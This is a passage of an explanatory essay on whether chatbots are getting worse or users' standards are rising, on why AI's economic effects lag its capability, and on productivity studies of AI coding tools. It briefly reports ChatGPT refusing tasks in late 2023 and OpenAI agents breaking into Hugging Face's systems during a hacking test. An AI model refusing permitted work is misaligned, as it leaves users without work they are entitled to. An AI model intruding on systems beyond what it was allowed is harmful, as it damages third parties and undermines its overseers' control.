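The most serious rival explanation is that the questions got harder, because people who learn what AI can do may bring it more difficult problems. The public data don't include the questions, only details such as their language and seven difficulty labels assigned by a language model. Accounting for the language, the labels and whether a question involved code or mathematics lowers the rise only to 1.63 points a month. But even with the length of the question and of the conversation added, these details explain just 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so they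 describe the questions crudely. The researchers estimate that unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend, or 2.7 times as much under a less favourable assumption.

Developers can also give a model new hidden instructions or a tighter length limit without changing the model itself. The researchers looked for signs of this in the length of each model's answers, and only 8 of the 40 models they checked appeared stable. Rejections also rose for pairs of those 8 models.

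A check against the website's code was less conclusive. Its developers changed the voting page 56 times. The trend fell to 1.03 points a month when the researchers measured it only between consecutive changes, and rose to 2.61 when they used only the eleven major changes as dividing lines. Both estimates show a rise, but its size clearly depends on the method.

Finally, the researchers looked at 18 frequently judged models separately. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. That average fell to 0.19 points a month after the researchers subtracted, for each model, the trend among pairs that didn't include it. So it's unlikely that many models were getting worse independently, though harder questions could still have affected all of them at once.

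### Better AI or less novelty

Even if the voters changed, better models may not be the reason. The average quality of models on Arena rose steadily over time, with a correlation of 0.99 between quality and date, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months.

The novelty may have worn off. When users complained about GPT-4 in July 2023, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing more of its flaws. In the threshold model, closer scrutiny lowers the perceived quality q, while a higher standard raises r. Both changes increase rejections, so the votes alone can't distinguish them. The arrival of new leading models doesn't settle the question either, because rejections of unchanged pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo reached Arena in April 2024 but rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived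 in May.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment in which researchers give some people stronger AI and others weaker AI, then ask everyone to rate the same saved answers. Including answers with known flaws could show whether people had become more observant or only more demanding.

No one appears to have replicated the study or published a detailed reply. Its data end in August 2024, and the rate can't simply be extended past then, since another 27 months at 1.71 points a month would add 46 points to the rejection rate. The voters also chose to spend time comparing AI models. Someone who uses one chatbot for recipes sees far fewer new models and may adapt more slowly.

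### When the product did get worse

Developers often change a chatbot without changing its name, so some complaints of decline are correct. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On prime numbers, the task that Cacioli mentions, the June version did far worse and had mostly stopped working through the problem. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it classified nearly every number as not prime.

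Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. They added 500 numbers that weren't prime and concluded that both versions of GPT-4 were mostly guessing, with March tending to answer "prime" and June "not prime". The published revision includes both kinds of number and still reports the large fall in accuracy. The two findings may both be right, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while the revised test included them, and the March version could correctly classify a number ending in 0 or 5 as not prime.

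The results for programming are easier to interpret. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With those marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, up from 52%. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but anyone whose software ran its replies directly had good reason to complain. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a difference between capability and behaviour.

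Sometimes answers get worse because of faults in the systems that run a model. In August 2025 Claude users began reporting worse answers, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced them to three bugs. One sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

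Claude Code users complained again in spring 2026. The underlying models hadn't changed, but on 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and on 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning after a long pause. On 16 April it told Claude to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more, and one later test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

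On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, without renaming it. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the update made answers to a set of health questions about 12% shorter and lowered the score on those questions from 50.4 to 48.2. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model. A user who thought ChatGPT had become less accurate was therefore right, on average, if they were comparing it with mid-October, but wrong if they were comparing it with August.

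People also complain when the developer reports no update. In late 2023 ChatGPT users said it was refusing tasks or telling them to do the work themselves. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and was looking into the problem, according to Telegraf Online's *OpenAI investighează reclamații potrivit cărora ChatGPT refuză să îndeplinească diverse sarcini*. The users' standards may have risen, the November model may already have been worse, or something around the model may have changed.

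### How to test a complaint

A user who has kept old answers can separate the two causes. Suppose someone rated a chatbot's answers 8 out of 10 last spring and gives its new answers to the same questions 6.5. The user then rates the saved answers again, mixed with the new ones and without dates, and this time gives them 7. The fall of 1.5 points has two parts:

fall = (old answers' rating then − old answers' rating now) + (old answers' rating now − new answers' rating now)

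The first part, 1 point, comes from a change in the user's standards, because the answers are the same. The other 0.5 points come from a change in the product. The method needs many questions and works less well if the user recognises the old answers.

A chatbot may also answer the same question differently when the model hasn't changed, so a test for change needs a baseline. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same opinion questions twice to both the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. On the second asking, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% changed, far more than chance would explain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline and cites newer evidence that models change while keeping the same name. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two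 months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Testers also need to use the product people are complaining about. In spring 2026, a programmer who sent test questions to Claude through Anthropic's developer interface would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in Claude Code and related products. Comparing benchmark scores from different dates can mislead too. Some users that spring pointed to falling scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft noticed that the scores came from different sets of tasks. He saw only small differences on the overlapping tasks, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*.

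Logs of real work can be better evidence. Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analysed thousands of Claude Code sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Anthropic's explanation covers only part of that period, because the first change it identified came in March.

Even without old answers or logs, a sudden drop in people's opinion of one chatbot suggests that the product changed, while a slow drop in their opinion of every chatbot suggests that their standards rose. Developers could check more directly by having people keep rating an unchanged model alongside the current one. If both models' ratings fall by the same amount, the raters or their questions have probably changed.

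A poll can't easily show whether a chatbot has got worse or its users' standards have risen. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports that in autumn 2026 more than 60% of over 1,200 voters in an Android Authority poll said Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters were readers who chose to take part, and they weren't comparing new answers with saved ones. Gemini can also choose a model automatically and move paying users to a weaker one when they reach a limit. Someone who started using Gemini more heavily could therefore get worse answers even if Google had changed nothing and the user's standards had stayed the same.

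## Why effects on society can lag behind capability

Daily life may change little even when a model improves and its users notice. A hospital's AI can draft a discharge letter in ten seconds, but the patient may still have to stay until evening because the pharmacy hasn't prepared the medicines. A better model does little to speed up many slow steps like this.

### One fast step in a slow job

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. His reasoning, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job whose steps follow one another.

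Suppose the whole job takes 1 unit of time. AI makes a share p of it s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part takes p/s, so:

speed-up = old time / new time = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI makes 30% of a job ten times faster, the job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its original time, which makes it 1/0.73 = 1.37 times faster overall. If a later model makes the same 30% a hundred times faster, the whole job becomes 1.42 times faster. The tenfold improvement between the two models speeds up the job by only about 4%.

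| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

For most jobs in the table, the share of the work AI can do matters more than how fast AI does it. The last few steps matter most. If AI speeds up the work it does a hundredfold, raising its share from 90% to 99% makes the whole job more than five times faster than it was at 90%. The effect of AI on a job could therefore stay modest for years and then grow steeply as AI takes over the remaining slow steps.

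In drug development, some of those steps are very hard to remove. Suppose a new medicine takes about ten years, three in the laboratory and seven in trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the medicine arrives after 7.3 years. Making that work a hundred times faster would save only about three more months. Researchers still have to give the drug to patients and observe the effects, and regulators still have to examine the results. This is partly why Cowen expects progress in the biosciences to reach consumers slowly.

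Amdahl's law can underestimate the benefit of AI because it assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. If AI helped researchers choose drugs so well that one in five passed its trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would still take seven years to test. The law can also overestimate the benefit when using AI adds work. If someone has to spend an hour checking the AI's part of a ten-hour job, the speed-up in the first example falls from 1.37 to 1.20.

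### How reliable is reliable enough

A firm may not let an agent do a job at all until the agent rarely fails. If a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the result, then:

chance of success = qⁿ

If a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, an agent that is right 95% of the time on each step completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

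Suppose a firm saves $20 whenever an agent handles an order correctly and loses $180 whenever it gets one wrong. The firm saves money overall only if the agent handles more than 90% of orders correctly.

| Reliability per step | Success on ten steps | Average gain or loss per order |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | −$110 |
| 95% | 60% | −$60 |
| 98% | 82% | −$17 |
| 99% | 90% | +$1 |
| 99.5% | 95% | +$10 |
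| 99.9% | 99% | +$18 |

Between the first row and the third, the agent's success rate more than doubles, but a sensible firm still wouldn't use it. Raising the success rate of each step by one more percentage point makes the agent just worth using. Someone who had watched this firm for years and concluded that AI would never affect it could be proved wrong within a few months.

Adoption would probably be less abrupt across a whole economy, because mistakes are much more serious for some firms than for others. A shop that can cancel a wrong order for free might start using agents when they are 60% reliable, while a hospital might not accept 99%. Adoption would be sudden only if many firms required similar levels of reliability.

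Real steps aren't independent either. An agent that misreads the instructions may get every later step wrong, while one that notices its mistakes can recover. If an agent with 95% reliability per step caught and corrected four out of five of its mistakes, its effective reliability would be 99% per step. Failures also tend to cluster in particular tasks, as they did when METR tested GPT-5. A firm that could tell in advance which tasks an agent always completes could hand those over long before the average success rate was good enough.

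But firms can't always tell in advance how reliable a system will be in use. *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's essay in Second Thoughts, cites a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After an experience like that, a hospital will probably want a long record of good results before it trusts the next tool.

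### Rebuilding the factory

A technology may also need changes in everything around it before it brings much benefit. In 1990, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, or output for a given amount of work and equipment. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric power.

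Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Steam-powered factories had a single huge engine, which drove all the machines at the same speed through belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit it. Many owners later replaced the engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else.

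Factories gained much more once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put machines in the order the work required and run only the ones they needed. But this required new buildings, new routines and workers with different skills, and few owners would have torn down a working factory to make the change. David and Gavin Wright later estimated that productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. The large gains came roughly forty years after the first generating stations, even though the motors had worked well since the 1890s.

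Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how this kind of reorganisation distorts economic statistics. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as what is left of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

The shares are the fractions of income that go to capital and to labour. New routines and newly trained staff are valuable assets, but the accounts mostly leave them out.

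A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce goods worth 100 a year. In the second year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 90 while labour and capital stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the firm has also produced a better way of working, worth perhaps another 10, which measured output leaves out. In the third year, all 100 workers make goods again, and output is 112. Measured productivity jumps by 24%, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the unrecorded investment. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

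Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock prices to estimate these hidden assets. If a firm's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they count the difference as intangible investment made alongside the equipment. They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure once the assets linked to computer hardware and software were included. They found that AI's effect was small but growing. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly, so if hype raises a share price, the estimate may count that increase as an asset.

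Because of the J-curve, flat productivity figures don't prove that a technology is having no effect. It may already be changing firms in ways the figures don't measure. But we would also expect flat figures from a technology that never raises productivity, so we can't use the J-curve to tell which kind we are looking at. Krugman considers electrification a good example but would give equal weight to other episodes, including the productivity boom from computers, which faded disappointingly early. There was also a great boom after the Second World War without any radical new technology behind it. Large gains may therefore follow a long wait for results, but they aren't guaranteed.

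### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will follow much the same course as electricity and the internet, and that its economic and social effects will take decades. They argue that AI methods, the applications people build with them, and adoption move at different speeds. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, one company creates a new language model and another uses it to improve a legal research tool, but law firms still have to adopt the tool in large numbers.

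*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides adoption into early use by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. The slides give an example, a measure and obstacles for each stage, some of which appear here.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
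| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps people | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

A benchmark score is evidence only about the first row. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

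The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones, because developers learn from how people use a product. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any person within hours. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades to develop, because developers had to test them in real traffic to find out what they did wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar limit wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing.

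In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Some readers had warmed to the original essay because GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a mistake, since they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. How good or bad a particular model is therefore isn't evidence for or against their view.

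They also warned against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The guide explains why adoption can still feel fast. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper, whereas today everyone gets a new AI feature at once and has to decide straight away whether to use it. They usually decide not to, but still feel pressured to choose.

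They also strengthen the argument from Amdahl's law by adding that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that AI does well, so that work seldom limits how fast a job gets done. Competition can cancel the remaining gains. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write three times as many documents, each side has more to read and the judge may need longer to decide.

The 1% figure can also support the opposite conclusion. GPT-5 automatically switched to a reasoning model when a question seemed to need one, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically. Users had not learned to choose these models themselves in nearly a year, and the switch made that unnecessary. Habits may therefore be a weaker barrier than organisations and laws, because a software update can't change those.

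A slow change can still be a large one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow in safety-critical work, but objects that the pair use these points to play down AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity suggests that they expect a large impact eventually. But "decades" describes only how long the change might take, and the example of electricity is no guide to how far AI will go.

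### Lambert's fifty years and Engels' pause

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a few weeks off for his wedding in 2026 and found it easy not to think about AI. He wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he had used it only for search and some creative work, such as a seating chart for his guests. He calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks most people have benefited only marginally from it so far.

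Lambert argues that AI's effects are hard to notice because it has given people few new things they can touch. The first industrial revolution brought cheaper clothes and cooking ware, and the second brought sewing machines, indoor plumbing and bicycles. AI's benefits may be larger but harder to see. If a family doctor prescribes a new life-saving cure that researchers found with AI, the patient may thank the doctor and never hear about the model.

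He describes the present as the first half decade of a "50-year diffusion process", a judgement he bases on history rather than a calculation. He expects adoption of AI that works deep inside businesses or as a personal assistant to rise from almost nothing to more than 90% within younger people's lifetimes. Yet he expects American homes and vehicles to look much the same in fifty years, apart from the spread of self-driving. Robots could change that, and he thinks people would quickly value an AI they could see doing something useful.

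Lambert worries that AI will mainly benefit people who work with information, roughly half of the American economy, while life stays the same for everyone else. He compares this with Engels' pause, the period from 1790 to 1840 when the British economy grew rapidly but working-class wages stagnated. It is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of factory workers in Manchester in the 1840s.

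Engels' pause weakens Lambert's contrast between AI and earlier revolutions. If British workers' wages stagnated for fifty years, many of them can't have felt much benefit from the first industrial revolution in its early decades. Their grandchildren were better placed to enjoy the cheap goods Lambert lists. A fair comparison would be between AI's first few years and the first few years of steam power, when most people would also have seen little change.

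The pause also differs from the delay in electrification, although Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite both as examples of a new technology's slow start. Factories gained little from electricity until they reorganised, but during the pause Britain's output was already growing fast while wages stood still. If AI followed the British pattern, productivity figures could look excellent while most households were no better off. People could then be right that AI had done nothing for them, even though the economy had changed a great deal.

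### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Comparisons of AI with steam or electricity all share a weakness. A motor couldn't redesign the factory, so someone had to draw the new floor plan and teach the workers a new routine, whereas a capable AI agent could do some of this work itself. It can operate a company's existing software through the same screens as the staff, and write the code that connects one system to another. *Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, similarly suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, while earlier technologies forced people to reorganise the job around them.

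If agents become good at this, they could greatly shorten the delay behind the J-curve. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, and the number of these engineers limits how many customers it can help. Agents that could do the engineers' work would largely remove that limit. They could also make new tools faster to learn, because users could describe tasks in plain words.

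Reliability could improve in the same way, since developers can use AI to find and fix an agent's mistakes. Once an agent passes a firm's threshold, the firm could start using it within days, without paying for a new building. So the thresholds explain why effects might be small today, but they give little reason to expect a slow rise afterwards.

Some integration work would remain. Much of what an organisation's staff know isn't written down, such as which supplier always delivers late or whose approval really matters. An agent could learn these things by asking or by working there for a while, though staff may not want to help it if they think it will replace them. Even with a better model, managers would still have to agree on which departments to shrink.

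Competition could push slower firms to adopt AI sooner. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups or lightly regulated countries might adopt it quickly and then outcompete everyone else, much as Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws. This could work in software or advertising, where a new firm can take customers from an old one within a few years. It would work less well in hospitals, where patients and insurers want evidence of safety and the law may require it.

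AI could also change society without most people adopting it. A laboratory that automated its research could discover a better battery, and people would buy the battery without having used a chatbot. This would bypass nearly all the slow steps on the users' side. But someone would still have to build a factory to make the battery, and a new drug would still need trials. By Amdahl's law, even instant discovery would only cut the ten years in the drug example to seven. Shortening the trials would require better ways to predict a drug's effects, or a society willing to accept weaker evidence.

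Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar argument against the idea that AI could improve itself so quickly that the usual delays disappear. They write that the most important limits lie outside the AI system, so better technical design can't remove them. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. METR's October 2026 assessment of faster progress at Anthropic makes that look less certain, though most of the evidence behind the assessment is secret.

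Their claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, already has a counterexample. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face didn't have to adopt the agents to be harmed by them. Slow diffusion can delay benefits that depend on people choosing to use AI, but it gives much less protection against harm from AI that other people are developing or using.

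Faster adoption wouldn't prevent another Engels' pause. If agents spread through offices in five years instead of fifty, output might rise sooner, but wages would still depend on who owned the agents and how many workers employers needed. Workers would also have less time to retrain or find other jobs.

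## What the figures on work, firms and jobs show

If slow steps hold back the effects of AI, we would expect people to save a lot of time on some tasks, firms to gain less, and the whole economy to gain less still. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools keep detailed records of their work.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They contributed regularly to large open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip usually determined whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used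 the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The result was +0.19, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 with it. The confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% increase in time. Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

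The developers logged their own time on each task, so they probably knew roughly how long the work took with AI. They more likely misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Many chatbot users miss improvements that tests can detect, but these programmers perceived a gain that wasn't there. A user's impression is therefore weak evidence for or against a gain.

The trial was a hard test for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew the projects well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could still help in other settings and later models could speed up even these developers.

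The trial may also have missed some of the work where AI helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says they left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. The developer could accept having been slower with the older models but found a slowdown with newer ones much harder to believe.

### Why METR struggled to repeat the trial

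METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools did better. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February. For the original developers, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, but the interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

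If the figures are taken at face value, in less than a year the original developers went from needing 1.19 times as long with AI as without it to needing 0.82 times as long. Their speed with AI, relative to working without it, rose by a factor of about 1.45. METR's time horizon grew about sevenfold between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the developers' gain, even if real, was much smaller than the growth in task length.

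METR doesn't trust the new estimates, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made more people refuse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

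Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for a third of their tasks and cuts the time for the rest by a tenth. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves about 23% of the developer's time overall. But if the developer keeps the first group of tasks out of the trial, the estimated saving will be only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. That reluctance suggests the tools had become more useful, but the first trial is a reason not to treat it as proof. People can also get used to a tool because it makes work less tiring, even if it doesn't save time.

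### What people say AI adds to their work

In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers were that AI had multiplied it by 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded.

The two answers can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in 20 minutes that would have taken her five hours by hand. She worked 15 times as fast, but if she would never have made the chart by hand, she hasn't saved five hours, and her gain is the chart's value to her project minus the 20 minutes she spent on it.

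Looking back, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. The estimate rose to 2 for March 2026, and the forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed the developers down. The two results don't contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and kinds of work, but they show how much estimates of AI's effect can depend on the method.

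METR also looked at the cases of seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen AI users may have been more likely to respond.

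The research literature has a similar bias. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of studies of AI coding assistants, Wittig (2026) found that positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective or statistical measures. The studies used 187 different measures, but a typical study used only five, so their results are hard to combine. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), which examines Microsoft's use of coding agents, cites another review in which satisfaction surveys were the most common measure of productivity. Counting the positive studies would therefore give too favourable an impression.

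### A company that set out to double its output

Company records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's memory. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. He measured this by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to check, and merging adds it to the main program.

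*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions favored AI adoption, since the company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and set no limits on their use. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Other things may have changed at the company over the same months. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after that developer first used AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate splits the gain into a jump on adoption and a further gain that grew as the developer used AI more:

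multiplier = e^(0.11 + 0.27) ≈ 1.46

Here 0.11 is the jump and 0.27 is the gain from continued use. By this estimate, AI raised output by about 46%. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact figure is uncertain. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet started gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These methods may underestimate AI's effect if that effect grows with use.

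The developers don't seem to have responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines of code to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The number of bug fixes rose even faster than the number of new features, but this is harder to interpret because the developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

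Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in parts of the code created since 2022, but by 12% in older parts, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits the METR trial, in which AI slowed people down on large, mature projects. The newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not fully explain the difference.

The data from Anthropic can't show whether a better model caused any particular increase in output, because output and use of AI were both rising steadily. Anthropic released three major models during the study, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and He and colleagues tried to estimate a separate effect for each release. As a check, they did the same for August 2025, when no major model came out, and found an apparent effect as large as those for the actual releases.

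Across the company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company increasingly relied on AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but problems such as hard-to-maintain code might take years to appear.

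### From code to software people use

A pull request is still an intermediate product, because nobody outside the company uses one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work beyond that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It studies three generations of tools from 2022 to 2026: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

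The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. A comparison with current non-users would have been less reliable, since many developers counted as non-users may use AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
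| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The widely quoted 180% is the increase in commits. That increase grew with each generation of tools, from 40% with autocomplete alone to 140% with the first kind of agent added. But releases rose by only 30%, because people still had to do much of the work between writing code and publishing it.

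Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI's output can replace that human work. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If we assume for illustration that both count equally at a single stage, this gives:

output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Code and human work both start at 1, so output is also 1. With human work held constant, doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and increasing it seventeenfold raises output to only 1.26. No further increase in code could raise output much above that.

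The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

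The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own staff, which could account for much of the benefit. Counting releases can also understate progress if each one contains more improvements than before. Even so, the figures show that a seventeenfold increase in code does not imply a seventeenfold increase in useful software.

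An estimate for a wider group of programmers is smaller still. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program trained to recognise AI-written code to analyse more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions, or blocks of code, in the United States, but has raised programmers' quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%. Programmers would presumably have written most of those functions themselves without AI.

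### How many firms use AI

Outside programming, most of the figures are about adoption. The best American source is a survey that the Census Bureau sends to businesses every two weeks, but the bureau has changed its main question about AI twice. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes all three versions.

Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The economist Nathan Goldschlag notes that this excludes some firms that do use AI, such as those that use it only to automate customer service. He reports that, by this definition, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Growth was fastest towards the end of that period. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts growth at 68% for the year to September 2025.

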